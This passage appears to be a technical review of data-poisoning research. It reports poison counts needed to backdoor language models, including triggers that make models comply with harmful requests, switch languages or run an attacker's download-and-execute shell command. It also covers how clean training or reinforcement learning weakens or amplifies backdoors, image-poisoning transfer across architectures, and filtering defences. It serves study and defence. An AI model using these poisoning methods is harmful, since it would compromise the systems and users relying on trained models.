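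The larger models were trained on more data, so there are two possible explanations. More clean data may not weaken this backdoor, or it may weaken it while larger models compensate by learning from fewer examples. The runs with half and twice the usual data favour the first explanation, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, with poisons making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended mainly on how many poisons the model had trained on. The attack needed more poisons when each batch contained a high proportion of them. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. When every example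 in a batch was poisoned, the attack reached a high success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 examples.

### Fine-tuning, and what clean training removes

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisons worked. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With all three datasets, the attack's success rate rose above 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisons.

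They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $P$ for the number of poisons:

$$\text{success rate}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{P}}.$$

Under this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisons needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The number grows roughly as $\log\log n$, so slowly that it is almost constant. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisons needed from 90 to 20.

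These counts come from attacks tested before any further training, and clean training can undo a backdoor. When the poisons came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. In the Pythia experiments, continued clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly. The speed depended on how the poisons had been mixed into the batches, although every mixture had initially produced a success rate near 100%.

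Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models to answer German questions in English, and 100 examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. The same kind of training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to teach them to call a tool controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, they did so in at most 0.2% of cases. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on other inputs. The attacker could make the tool always return correct answers, so calling it earned the model a higher reward than working alone.

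### What the 250 documents leave open

Even the gibberish backdoor may need fewer than 250 poisoned documents, as the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250. The documents were not optimised, so the experiments cannot show how far optimisation might lower that threshold. Anthropic, one of the institutions behind the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

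Optimisation may help less with text than with images. An attacker poisoning text could write the trigger and the desired behaviour directly into the training data, much as an attacker who controls labels can insert the target image with the wrong label. Direct poisons worked better than optimised ones in the experiments of Wallace and colleagues and in *Winter Soldier*. The case for optimising text is stronger when the attacker has to hide the trigger or the behaviour.

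### Web comments and company preferences

Two studies from 2026 set the poison budget as a share of the training data. In July, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment would end up in a training set by multiplying three rates. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters:

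$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.13\%.$$

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the data. But 250 comments contain much less text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about 9,400 words, while the 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens.

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues wrote short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed these into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, where the texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then counted how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

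Although the budgets were shares, the results fit a fixed amount of poison fairly well. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so a larger model received more poison at the same share. Some pairs of models therefore saw similar amounts of poison at shares that differed by a factor of ten:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million weights, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million weights, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
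| 0.5–0.6 million | 150 million weights, 0.01%: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion weights, 0.001%: +11.2 points |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million weights, 0.1%: +18.6 points | 709 million weights, 0.01%: +17.6 points |
| 5–6 million | 150 million weights, 0.1%: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion weights, 0.01%: +18.7 points |

The points are increases over a clean model of the same size. In three of the four pairs, the effects are within two points of each other.

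Fine-tuning on clean instructions removed more of the effect from larger models. At a poison share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. At 0.001%, the larger models again lost a greater proportion, but the remaining effect was similar in the smallest and largest models, at 1.8 and 2.3 points.

### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite trend in October, for a more dangerous behaviour. Researchers from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained them to carry out tasks by writing shell commands. The backdoor was meant to make them write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic",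 which an employee's own request might include.

All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so the number and share of poisoned tokens were the same at every model size. After pretraining, the models went through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning on shell tasks.

Hu and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the malicious command. They argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. This measure gives much higher figures than the share of individual responses:

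| Model | Prompts with at least one success in 32 | Individual responses that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% |

If every response had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the first measure would equal $1-(1-p)^{32}$, so a 2% chance would give 48%. For the middle model, a chance of 10.9% would give 97.5%, but the actual figure is 51.9%, so the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs. The second column is closer to the success rates that most other studies report.

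The larger models were more vulnerable on both measures, and the amount of poison cannot explain the difference. However, the runs varied a lot, with the middle model's result on the first measure ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds.

The two trends may differ because Hu and colleagues' backdoor had a trigger and the preference in Graf and colleagues' study did not. Clean fine-tuning data would rarely contain the trigger, so it might leave the backdoor intact, while ordinary fine-tuning could act directly on the preference. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the studies also used different behaviours, model sizes and measures.

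The content of the poisons strongly affected the results. The table shows results for documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a description of a software change. When the poisons were sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the largest model's result on the first measure was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. Sun and colleagues likewise found, in fine-tuning, that the design of the poisons affected success more than the size of the model did. The average success rate of their attacks fell from 34% when the model had to write 100 words to 12% when it had to write 1,000.

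A budget of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, and much smaller budgets mostly failed. In all five runs with 250 documents, the success rate after the full training was zero. With 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, even when one successful response out of 32 was enough to count. These documents averaged 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the success rates from the smallest to the largest model were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Hu and colleagues ran each of these low-budget tests only once, so the figures cannot establish a threshold, but they do show that 250 documents are not always enough to poison a language model.

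### Why some attacks need a share

Lu and colleagues' minimum budget for reaching a chosen bad model explains why some attacks need more poisons as the clean data grows. Their Gradient Cancelling attack looks for poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the bad weights $w$. In a logistic regression, let $m=y\,w^\top x$ be the margin by which the bad model classifies a poison as labelled. The component of the poison's gradient along $w$ is then proportional to

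$$w^\top\nabla_w\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)=-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This quantity has a minimum of about −0.278, at $m\approx1.28$. At much larger margins, the model has already learned the poison and the gradient almost disappears, while at negative margins the poison moves the model in the wrong direction. Making one poison more extreme therefore cannot replace using a large number of them.

If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the $N_c$ clean examples at the bad weights, the $P$ poisons can cancel the total only if

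$$\frac{P}{N_c}\ \ge\ \frac{w^\top\bar g}{0.278}.$$

For example, if $w^\top\bar g=0.01$, the attacker needs at least 3.6% as many poisons as clean examples, or 36 poisons for 1,000 clean examples and 1,800 for 50,000. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the gradients also have to cancel in every other direction. When $w^\top\bar g$ is zero or negative, the clean data has no opposing gradient in this direction, so the bound is zero.

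Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a more general rule in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisons. They proved this for several simple problems.

For example, suppose one training example in 500 carries the information needed to classify a rare kind of input. A learner then needs about 500 examples to see that information once, and a training set of 50,000 contains it about 100 times. An attacker who adds about 100 contradictory examples can make the right answer impossible to tell from the wrong one. The number of poisons a learner can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset, but it is smaller for inputs that are harder to learn. The conjecture describes the best possible learner, so an ordinary learner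 may fail with fewer poisons.

### Why one poison can be enough

A backdoor avoids this competition if the clean data contains nothing like the trigger. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks* gives a formal version of this idea for linear models and for networks with ReLU activations, a common type of neural network. The main argument for a linear support vector machine is short. Training minimises

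$$\frac12\|f\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f^\top x_i\big),$$

where $f$ holds the weights. The attacker adds one poison $x_p=ru$ with label $+1$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $r$ is the poison's strength.

Suppose training ended without fitting the poison, so that $f^\top x_p<1$. The poison would then contribute $-Cr$ to the gradient along $u$. The penalty on large weights contributes less than $1/r$ in that direction, and the clean data contributes at most $CS$, where $S=\sum_i|x_i^\top u|$. At a minimum these contributions must add up to zero, which is impossible if

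$$r>S+\frac{1}{Cr}.$$

A strong enough poison therefore always succeeds. The trained weights satisfy $f^\top u\ge1/r$, so adding a patch $tu$ to any input raises its score by at least $t/r$, and a large enough $t$ makes the prediction positive.

If the clean data has no component along the direction $u$, then $S=0$, and with $C=1$ any strength above 1 is enough, however large the training set is. If each of 50,000 clean examples has a component of 0.01 along $u$, this simple argument requires a strength of more than 500. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses a probabilistic version of the argument, in which the attack succeeds with high probability when the strength is large enough.

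The attacker has replaced many poisons with one very strong one, which a perturbation bound would often rule out. Checkerboard came close to this while staying within such a bound, because natural images hardly contain its pattern. Souly and colleagues' trigger was also absent from ordinary text, which may be why the number of poisons it needed hardly grew.

### How much depends on the target

An attack on one ordinary image falls between these cases, because the clean data may contain many similar images or very few. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which images would be hard to poison. Most of their 900 gradient-matching attacks succeeded every time, but about a sixth usually failed.

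Their simplest predictor is how reliably clean networks classify the target throughout training. They train $M$ networks without poisons for $K$ epochs each and calculate

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\{f_{m,k}(x^t)=y^t\},$$

where $f_{m,k}$ is network $m$ after epoch $k$ and $y^t$ is the target's true label. EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy and is simply the fraction of correct predictions. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 networks and 40 epochs, or 4,000 predictions per image. A variant for unlabelled images uses the most frequent prediction in place of the true label.

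Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, using 500 poisons. For planes, the success rate was 47.28% for high-EPA images and 93.83% for low-EPA images. A clean network's final confidence predicted success poorly. In one comparison, two groups of planes had an average confidence above 99.8%, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other.

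Attacking some of the easy targets gained little, because clean networks would probably have misclassified them anyway. They classified one picture of a car correctly in fewer than 3% of predictions, and the attack on it succeeded 98.61% of the time, though the attacker still had to produce a particular wrong label. The clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of images and wrong labels. Xu and colleagues removed those pairs when they tested their finer predictors.

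The difference between targets is clearest at small budgets. These are success rates for dogs:

| Poisons | Share of CIFAR-10 | Dogs with high EPA | Dogs with low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 375 | 0.75% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 500 | 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |

Reaching 95% took 125 poisons for the easy dogs and 375 for the hard ones. In another test, which used the ten easiest and ten hardest targets, 50 poisons gave a 70% success rate on the easy targets. On the hard ones, 500 poisons gave 63.8%, and increasing the budget to 2,500 raised that only to 72.5%. These rates are imprecise because there were so few targets, but chance is unlikely to explain why the hard targets needed about fifty times as many poisons for a similar success rate.

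EPA separates extreme cases better than ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with attack success was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, some of the supposedly easy targets were harder to poison than the supposedly hard ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks' predictions were erratic because there were too few images per class to learn from.

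### Predicting the hardest wrong label

EPA gives every wrong label the same score, but a plane may be easier to pass off as a bird than as a frog. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate a poisoning distance. They take the gradient of the loss on the target with the adversarial label, and find the smallest single training step along it that makes a clean network give that label:

$$\delta=\min\big\{\eta>0:\ f(x^t;\,\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};\theta))=y^{\text{adv}}\big\}.$$

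In the earlier logistic example, the target had a score of 3, and a step of size 1 on the mislabelled target lowered that score by 4.76. The distance is therefore $3/4.76\approx0.63$. The calculation needs only the trained weights and takes about a second for all nine wrong labels of a CIFAR-10 image.

The fourth predictor, $\tau$, applies a multiclass version of Lu and colleagues' bound to the weights reached by that step. It estimates the smallest share of poisons that could keep the model at those weights. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong label to produce with the hardest. The distance and $\tau$ were each larger for the hardest label in eight of the ten classes, and both failed for horses.

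The average values of $\tau$ in this comparison were between 0.04% and 0.34%, or about 20 to 170 poisons, while many attacks with 500 poisons still failed. Better optimisation might close some of this gap, but the bound could also be far below what any real attack can achieve, because satisfying it does not guarantee that suitable poisons exist. The bound also applies to only one convenient set of weights. A victim could make the same mistake with other weights that take fewer poisons to reach, so $\tau$ is not a strict minimum for changing the prediction.

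## Whether poisons transfer to other models and training settings

Most of the counts so far come from victims that closely resembled the attacker's surrogate. A real victim can differ from the surrogate in its initial weights, architecture or training procedure (including data augmentation, the optimiser and the length of training). A victim trained from scratch always has different initial weights. Whether the architecture and procedure also differ depends on how much the attacker can find out about the victim.

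### New initial weights

The same poisons can succeed against one victim and fail against another, even if the two victims differ only in their random seeds. Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison to compute six sets of 500 poisoned dog images, all aimed at the same bird, and trained 300 victims on each set. The six sets were about equally effective, each succeeding against about half of its victims. The outcome therefore depended much more on random choices in the victim's training than on the attacker's.

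Poisoning more of the training set makes the result more predictable. In another test on the same bird, Huang and colleagues trained 72 victim models at each of several poisoning rates. With 5% of the training set poisoned, nearly all the victims gave the adversarial label, but only some did at 0.5%.

### Why early results could not be compared

By 2020, researchers had tested almost every attack under different conditions from the others. They had tried feature collision and Convex Polytope only on networks trained with the Adam optimiser, although most developers of image classifiers used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Some tests used variants of AlexNet, an older network that few victims would choose. Several "transfer learning" tests fine-tuned the victim model on images from its original training set. Backdoor attacks used triggers of different sizes, and shrinking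 one attack's patch from 8 by 8 to 3 by 3 pixels cut its success rate from 69% to 20%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. Two were backdoors. Hidden Trigger is a backdoor version of feature collision, and Clean-Label Backdoor distorts images to make them hard to classify, then pastes the trigger onto them.

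| Setting | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Hidden Trigger | Clean-Label Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 69% | 86% |
| Augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% | 11% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 25% | 2% |
| Surrogate and victim of different architectures | 4% | 16% | 2% | 86% |

The original Convex Polytope test already used a ResNet-18 victim and the original Clean-Label Backdoor test used two different architectures, so those two entries repeat the first row. The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for Convex Polytope with augmentation and SGD.

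Some of these drops reflect an attack that was weak against the target network, rather than a failure to transfer. Feature collision succeeded 4% of the time against ResNet-18 when the attacker made the poisons on AlexNet, but it apparently did no better when the attacker made them on ResNet-18. Convex Polytope is a clearer case of failed transfer, since it worked well on ResNet-18 but the same poisons usually failed against MobileNet-V2.

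Both attacks did slightly worse on the hand-picked pairs of classes tested in the original papers than on random pairs, so the choice of pairs had not inflated the original success rates. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs.

### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark from this work. It tests every attack on the same randomly chosen targets and base images, with a perturbation bound of 8. The attacker receives one trained network to use as a surrogate.

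In one part of the benchmark, the victim freezes an extractor trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The extractor is either the attacker's own ResNet-18 or a VGG11 or MobileNet-V2 that the attacker has not seen. In the other part, the victim trains one of these three architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons.

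| Attack | Frozen extractor, known to the attacker | Frozen extractor, unseen architecture | From scratch, average of three architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Hidden Trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

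An appendix gives lower figures for some of the frozen-extractor tests, such as 24% and 4.5% for Convex Polytope, but the pattern is the same. The contrast was sharper on TinyImageNet, where Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every trial against the known extractor but in only 10.5% of trials against unseen ones.

### The same attacks in 2026

*SAGE*, published in October 2026, introduces a defence but also reports how three of these attacks perform without one. Each figure comes from 20 trials on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and ResNet-18 victims:

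| Attack | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=16$ | $\varepsilon=22$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, frozen extractor | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope, frozen extractor | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% |

These runs do not test transfer to another architecture. In the first two attacks, the attacker has the victim's extractor. In gradient matching, the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure, so the victim's model differs from the attacker's only in its random seed.

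The 75% for gradient matching is much higher than the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured on ResNet-18 with the same budget and bound. The gap is almost three times its standard error, so it probably reflects a difference in set-up as well as chance. The frozen-extractor runs are even harder to compare with the original benchmark, because they used 20 times as many poisons and their undefended networks reached about 95% accuracy, compared with about 80% for ResNet-18 in the original.

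On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 30% of 20 trials against a VGG-16 trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found 44% in 25 trials, but with samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

*SAGE* also reports results, without defences, for backdoors that poison 1% of CIFAR-10. Narcissus optimises its trigger on a surrogate trained mostly on a different dataset, plus CIFAR-10 images from only the class under attack. It still succeeded on 91% of test images with the trigger. Three versions of another attack, which uses a fixed trigger and optimises only which images to poison, succeeded on 90–94%. An attacker can therefore succeed without the victim's full training set, at least with a backdoor and 500 poisons.

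### Another architecture

Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the from-scratch part of the benchmark with different sets of surrogates:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two networks of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

In tests by Geiping and colleagues, poisons made on a single ResNet-18 worked almost as well on MobileNet-V2, which they describe as a similar architecture, but rarely worked on VGG11. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a success rate of only 25% on MobileNet-V2 for the same attack. With about 100 trials in each test, chance could account for the difference between the two MobileNet-V2 results.

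Crafting poisons on four ResNet-18s instead of one helped against other ResNet-18s but not against the other architectures, so poisons that work across many sets of weights do not necessarily work across architectures. Using a group of mixed architectures raised the success rate on VGG11 from 8% to 35%, and a single set of poisons could then threaten all three kinds of victim model.

However, the mixed group contained two VGG11 networks, so the 35% measures transfer to new weights in a known architecture. The result is useful to an attacker who can list the architectures a victim might choose, but it does not show that a mixed group would help against an architecture not on the list.

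Gradient matching can succeed against VGG networks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports tests that used VGG-13, a slightly deeper relative of VGG11, as both surrogate and victim. The attack succeeded 78–100% of the time on targets of easy or medium difficulty, and 9–22% of the time on hard ones. So the 8% success rate on VGG11 is probably due more to the mismatch between surrogate and victim than to any special resistance, although the two tests used different targets.

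Mixed surrogates also helped the feature-space attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the budget in their frozen-extractor test to 250 poisons, or 10% of the fine-tuning data:

| Attack | Surrogates | Known extractor | Other extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | One | 93% | 17% |
| Feature collision | Several architectures | 79% | 69% |
| Convex Polytope | One | 49% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | Several architectures | 47% | 37% |

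Feature collision became less successful on the known extractor because the poisons had to work on several networks at once, but its success rose far more on the "other" architectures. It is unclear from the description whether those architectures were among the surrogates. If they were, the gains have the same limitation as the 35% on VGG11.

Poisons can also transfer better in one direction between two architectures than in the other. Huang and colleagues made MetaPoison poisons on each of three architectures and tested them on the other two. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other networks, but poisons made on VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet20. They suggest this is because their VGG13 had no batch normalisation, which might have kept the poisons from overfitting to the surrogate. They advise an attacker to use the strongest available architecture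 as the surrogate.

These are the best results for transfer to an architecture that was absent from the surrogates, but the test was narrow. Every target was a bird image that the attack tried to get classified as a dog, and the victim models were trained without data augmentation. Geiping and colleagues also found that gradient-matching poisons could transfer between architectures on ImageNet, with 0.1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16.

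### Another training procedure

Data augmentation is the best-studied change in procedure. A victim who randomly crops and flips images never trains on exactly the pixels that the attacker optimised. The cropped poison has a different gradient, which may no longer point the way the attacker intended. Geiping and colleagues measured the effect on gradient matching against ResNet-18 with 500 poisons and a bound of 16:

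| Surrogates | Attacker simulates augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100% |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.5% |
| 8 | No | No (probably a misprint for "yes") | 78.75% |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

Augmentation removed about two thirds of the attack's success, but the attacker recovered most of the lost success by simulating the augmentation during optimisation. Simulating it forces the attacker to find perturbations whose gradients stay useful across many versions of the same image.

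The paper marks the victim in the third row as training without augmentation. If that is correct, eight surrogates did worse than one, which would contradict the caption's description of simulated augmentation as a substitute for a large group of surrogates. If the victim did use augmentation, the row shows that more surrogates also make poisons more robust to it, though they take much more computation. The figures come from only ten targets, and the 32.5% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, but that is far too small to explain the drop.

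MetaPoison seemed less sensitive to the victim's training settings. Huang and colleagues made poisons with one fixed learning rate and batch size and without augmentation or other regularisation, then trained 300 victims for each variation in these settings. Augmentation and large changes in learning rate or batch size reduced the success rate only somewhat, perhaps because MetaPoison used 24 surrogates. But these victims were six-layer networks. In Geiping and colleagues' comparison, where ResNet-18 victims were trained with augmentation, MetaPoison succeeded less than half the time.

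The optimiser's effect varies between attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks with augmentation, Convex Polytope succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% with SGD. Feature collision's rates were 42% and 51% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that SGD makes networks significantly harder to poison, but when both optimisers are used with augmentation, only the Convex Polytope results support this. The attacker apparently had the newly trained network in each case, so these results show how vulnerable each network was, not whether poisons made under one optimiser work under another. The metagradient attack gives more direct evidence about whether poisons transfer between training procedures, since its poisons kept most of their effect under ordinary training.

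Long training does not seem to remove the effect of poisons. MetaPoison's victims train for much longer than its surrogates. Huang and colleagues tracked the adversarial loss throughout the victims' 200 epochs and found that it separated by budget, then levelled off without drifting back towards the level of a clean network. This held even though the victims had fitted the training set almost perfectly after about 50 epochs.

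### Google Cloud AutoML

Researchers have twice tested optimised poisons on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hid its architecture and training procedure. Customers uploaded labelled images, chose a training budget and received a trained model.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images that they had poisoned using ResNet20 surrogates. They trained 20 models at each poison budget, two for each of ten target birds. Poisoning 250 images (0.5%) caused more than 15% of the models to classify the target bird as a dog, and accuracy on other images hardly changed. The attack succeeded on only a few models, but the attacker had no information about the victim's network.

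Geiping and colleagues tested their attack on ImageNet, using a public ResNet-18 as the surrogate. They wanted one picture of an otter to be classified as a Labrador retriever. They poisoned 0.1% of the images and allowed pixel changes of up to 32, four times the bound in their main ImageNet result. "Labrador retriever" was among the top five predictions in all five models they trained, but it was the top prediction in only one.

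By the usual definition, that is a success rate of 20%. With so few runs, the true rate for this otter could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%, and the test doesn't measure the rate for other targets. Together, the two experiments, both from 2020, show that poisons can affect a service whose workings are hidden, but that they succeed much less often than when attackers know the architecture.

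### Why some poisons transfer

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues explain transfer with a first-order approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the poison's pixels, measured on the victim, and $\hat g$ the same gradient measured on the surrogate. The attacker can see only $\hat g$. If they move the poison a small distance $r$ in that direction, the objective on the victim rises by about

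$$r\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|}=r\,\|g\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. With the victim's own model, the attacker could achieve $r\,\|g\|$, so the cosine is the fraction of the effect that survives the transfer. This is a different cosine from the one in gradient matching, which compares gradients with respect to the weights.

Suppose a poison has two pixels, the surrogate's gradient is $(4,3)$ and the victim's is $(4,-3)$. The gradients have the same sign for the first pixel and opposite signs for the second. Their cosine is $(16-9)/25=0.28$, so if the attack limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the poison has 28% of the effect it could have had on the victim. Most image attacks instead limit each pixel separately. The attacker then raises both pixels by $\varepsilon$ and gains $4\varepsilon-3\varepsilon=\varepsilon$ on the victim, which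 is 14% of the possible $7\varepsilon$.

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify. The first is the size of $g$, which depends only on the victim. Strong regularisation usually makes $g$ smaller, so the victim is harder to poison with any surrogate. In a support vector machine, for example, the gradient is proportional to the poison's weight $\alpha_c$, and stronger regularisation lowers the cap $C$ on that weight. The second factor is the cosine, which depends on how similarly the surrogate and the victim respond to changes in the poison.

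The third factor is how much the surrogate's objective would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a different sample of data. If the objective would change a lot, the best poison for one surrogate may exploit a peculiarity of that network. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend simpler or more strongly regularised surrogates. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' advice to use the strongest architecture, but Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models of the same type. Batch normalisation may also have a regularising effect, which would fit their explanation of why ResNet20 made a better surrogate than VGG13.

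They tested the theory on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, mostly with simple classifiers, and report that the results supported it. All their poisoning attacks aimed to reduce accuracy. The theory is at best a rough guide to targeted attacks on deep networks, because the attacker takes hundreds of steps and the gradients change along the way.

The same reasoning suggests why several surrogates help, and why the benefit is limited. As a simplified model, suppose every network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length $s$ that is unique to that network, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If the attacker averages the gradients of $K$ surrogates, the cosine with a new victim's gradient is

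$$\cos\varphi=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+s^2/K)(1+s^2)}}.$$

With $s=2$, the cosine is 0.20 with one surrogate and 0.35 with six, and it cannot exceed 0.45 however many are used. The limit exists because averaging removes what is specific to each surrogate but adds no information about what is specific to the victim. Averaging four ResNet-18s also leaves in place the features they share that a VGG11 lacks. Infusion used a single surrogate, and its poisons transferred inconsistently between a ResNet and a simpler network, which also fits this explanation.

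Apart from the simple classifiers, every victim of known architecture in these tests was a convolutional network. None was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. A convolutional surrogate may share less with a transformer than ResNet-18 shares with VGG11, and the difference between those two cut gradient matching's success from 45% to 8%. But the theory cannot predict the result without a measurement of how well the gradients align, so success rates on convolutional networks are not a reliable estimate for transformers.

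## How defences change the success of optimised poisons

Almost all the success rates so far are for attacks on victims who trained on the poisoned data without any defence. A victim can instead clean the data first, train in a way that limits the poisons' effect, or repair the model afterwards.

A defence can look stronger than it is if the attacker in the test doesn't know about it, because any change to the victim's training creates a mismatch with the attacker's surrogate. Gradient matching, for example, lost most of its success when the victim used ordinary data augmentation, until the attacker simulated the augmentation too. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, make this point about their own defence and let the attacker train the surrogate with the same defence and settings. Few other tests of defences give the attacker this knowledge.

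### Filtering out suspicious examples

Feature collision puts a picture of a frog among the airplanes in feature space, so a filter can look for images that sit among those of another class. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. Two other filters examine one class at a time. Activation clustering divides the class's feature vectors into two groups and removes the smaller one. Spectral signatures removes the images that lie furthest out along the direction in which the class's features vary most.

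Geiping and colleagues tested all three filters against Bullseye Polytope, with 500 poisons, a frozen extractor and $\varepsilon=16$. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials without a defence. Activation clustering and spectral signatures reduced the success rate to zero and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, while Deep k-NN left the success rate at 75%. The researchers set the filters up with the exact number of poisons, which made the task easier. Deep k-NN did much better against the same attack in the *SAGE* tests, where between 0% and 20% of attacks succeeded, so its results seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

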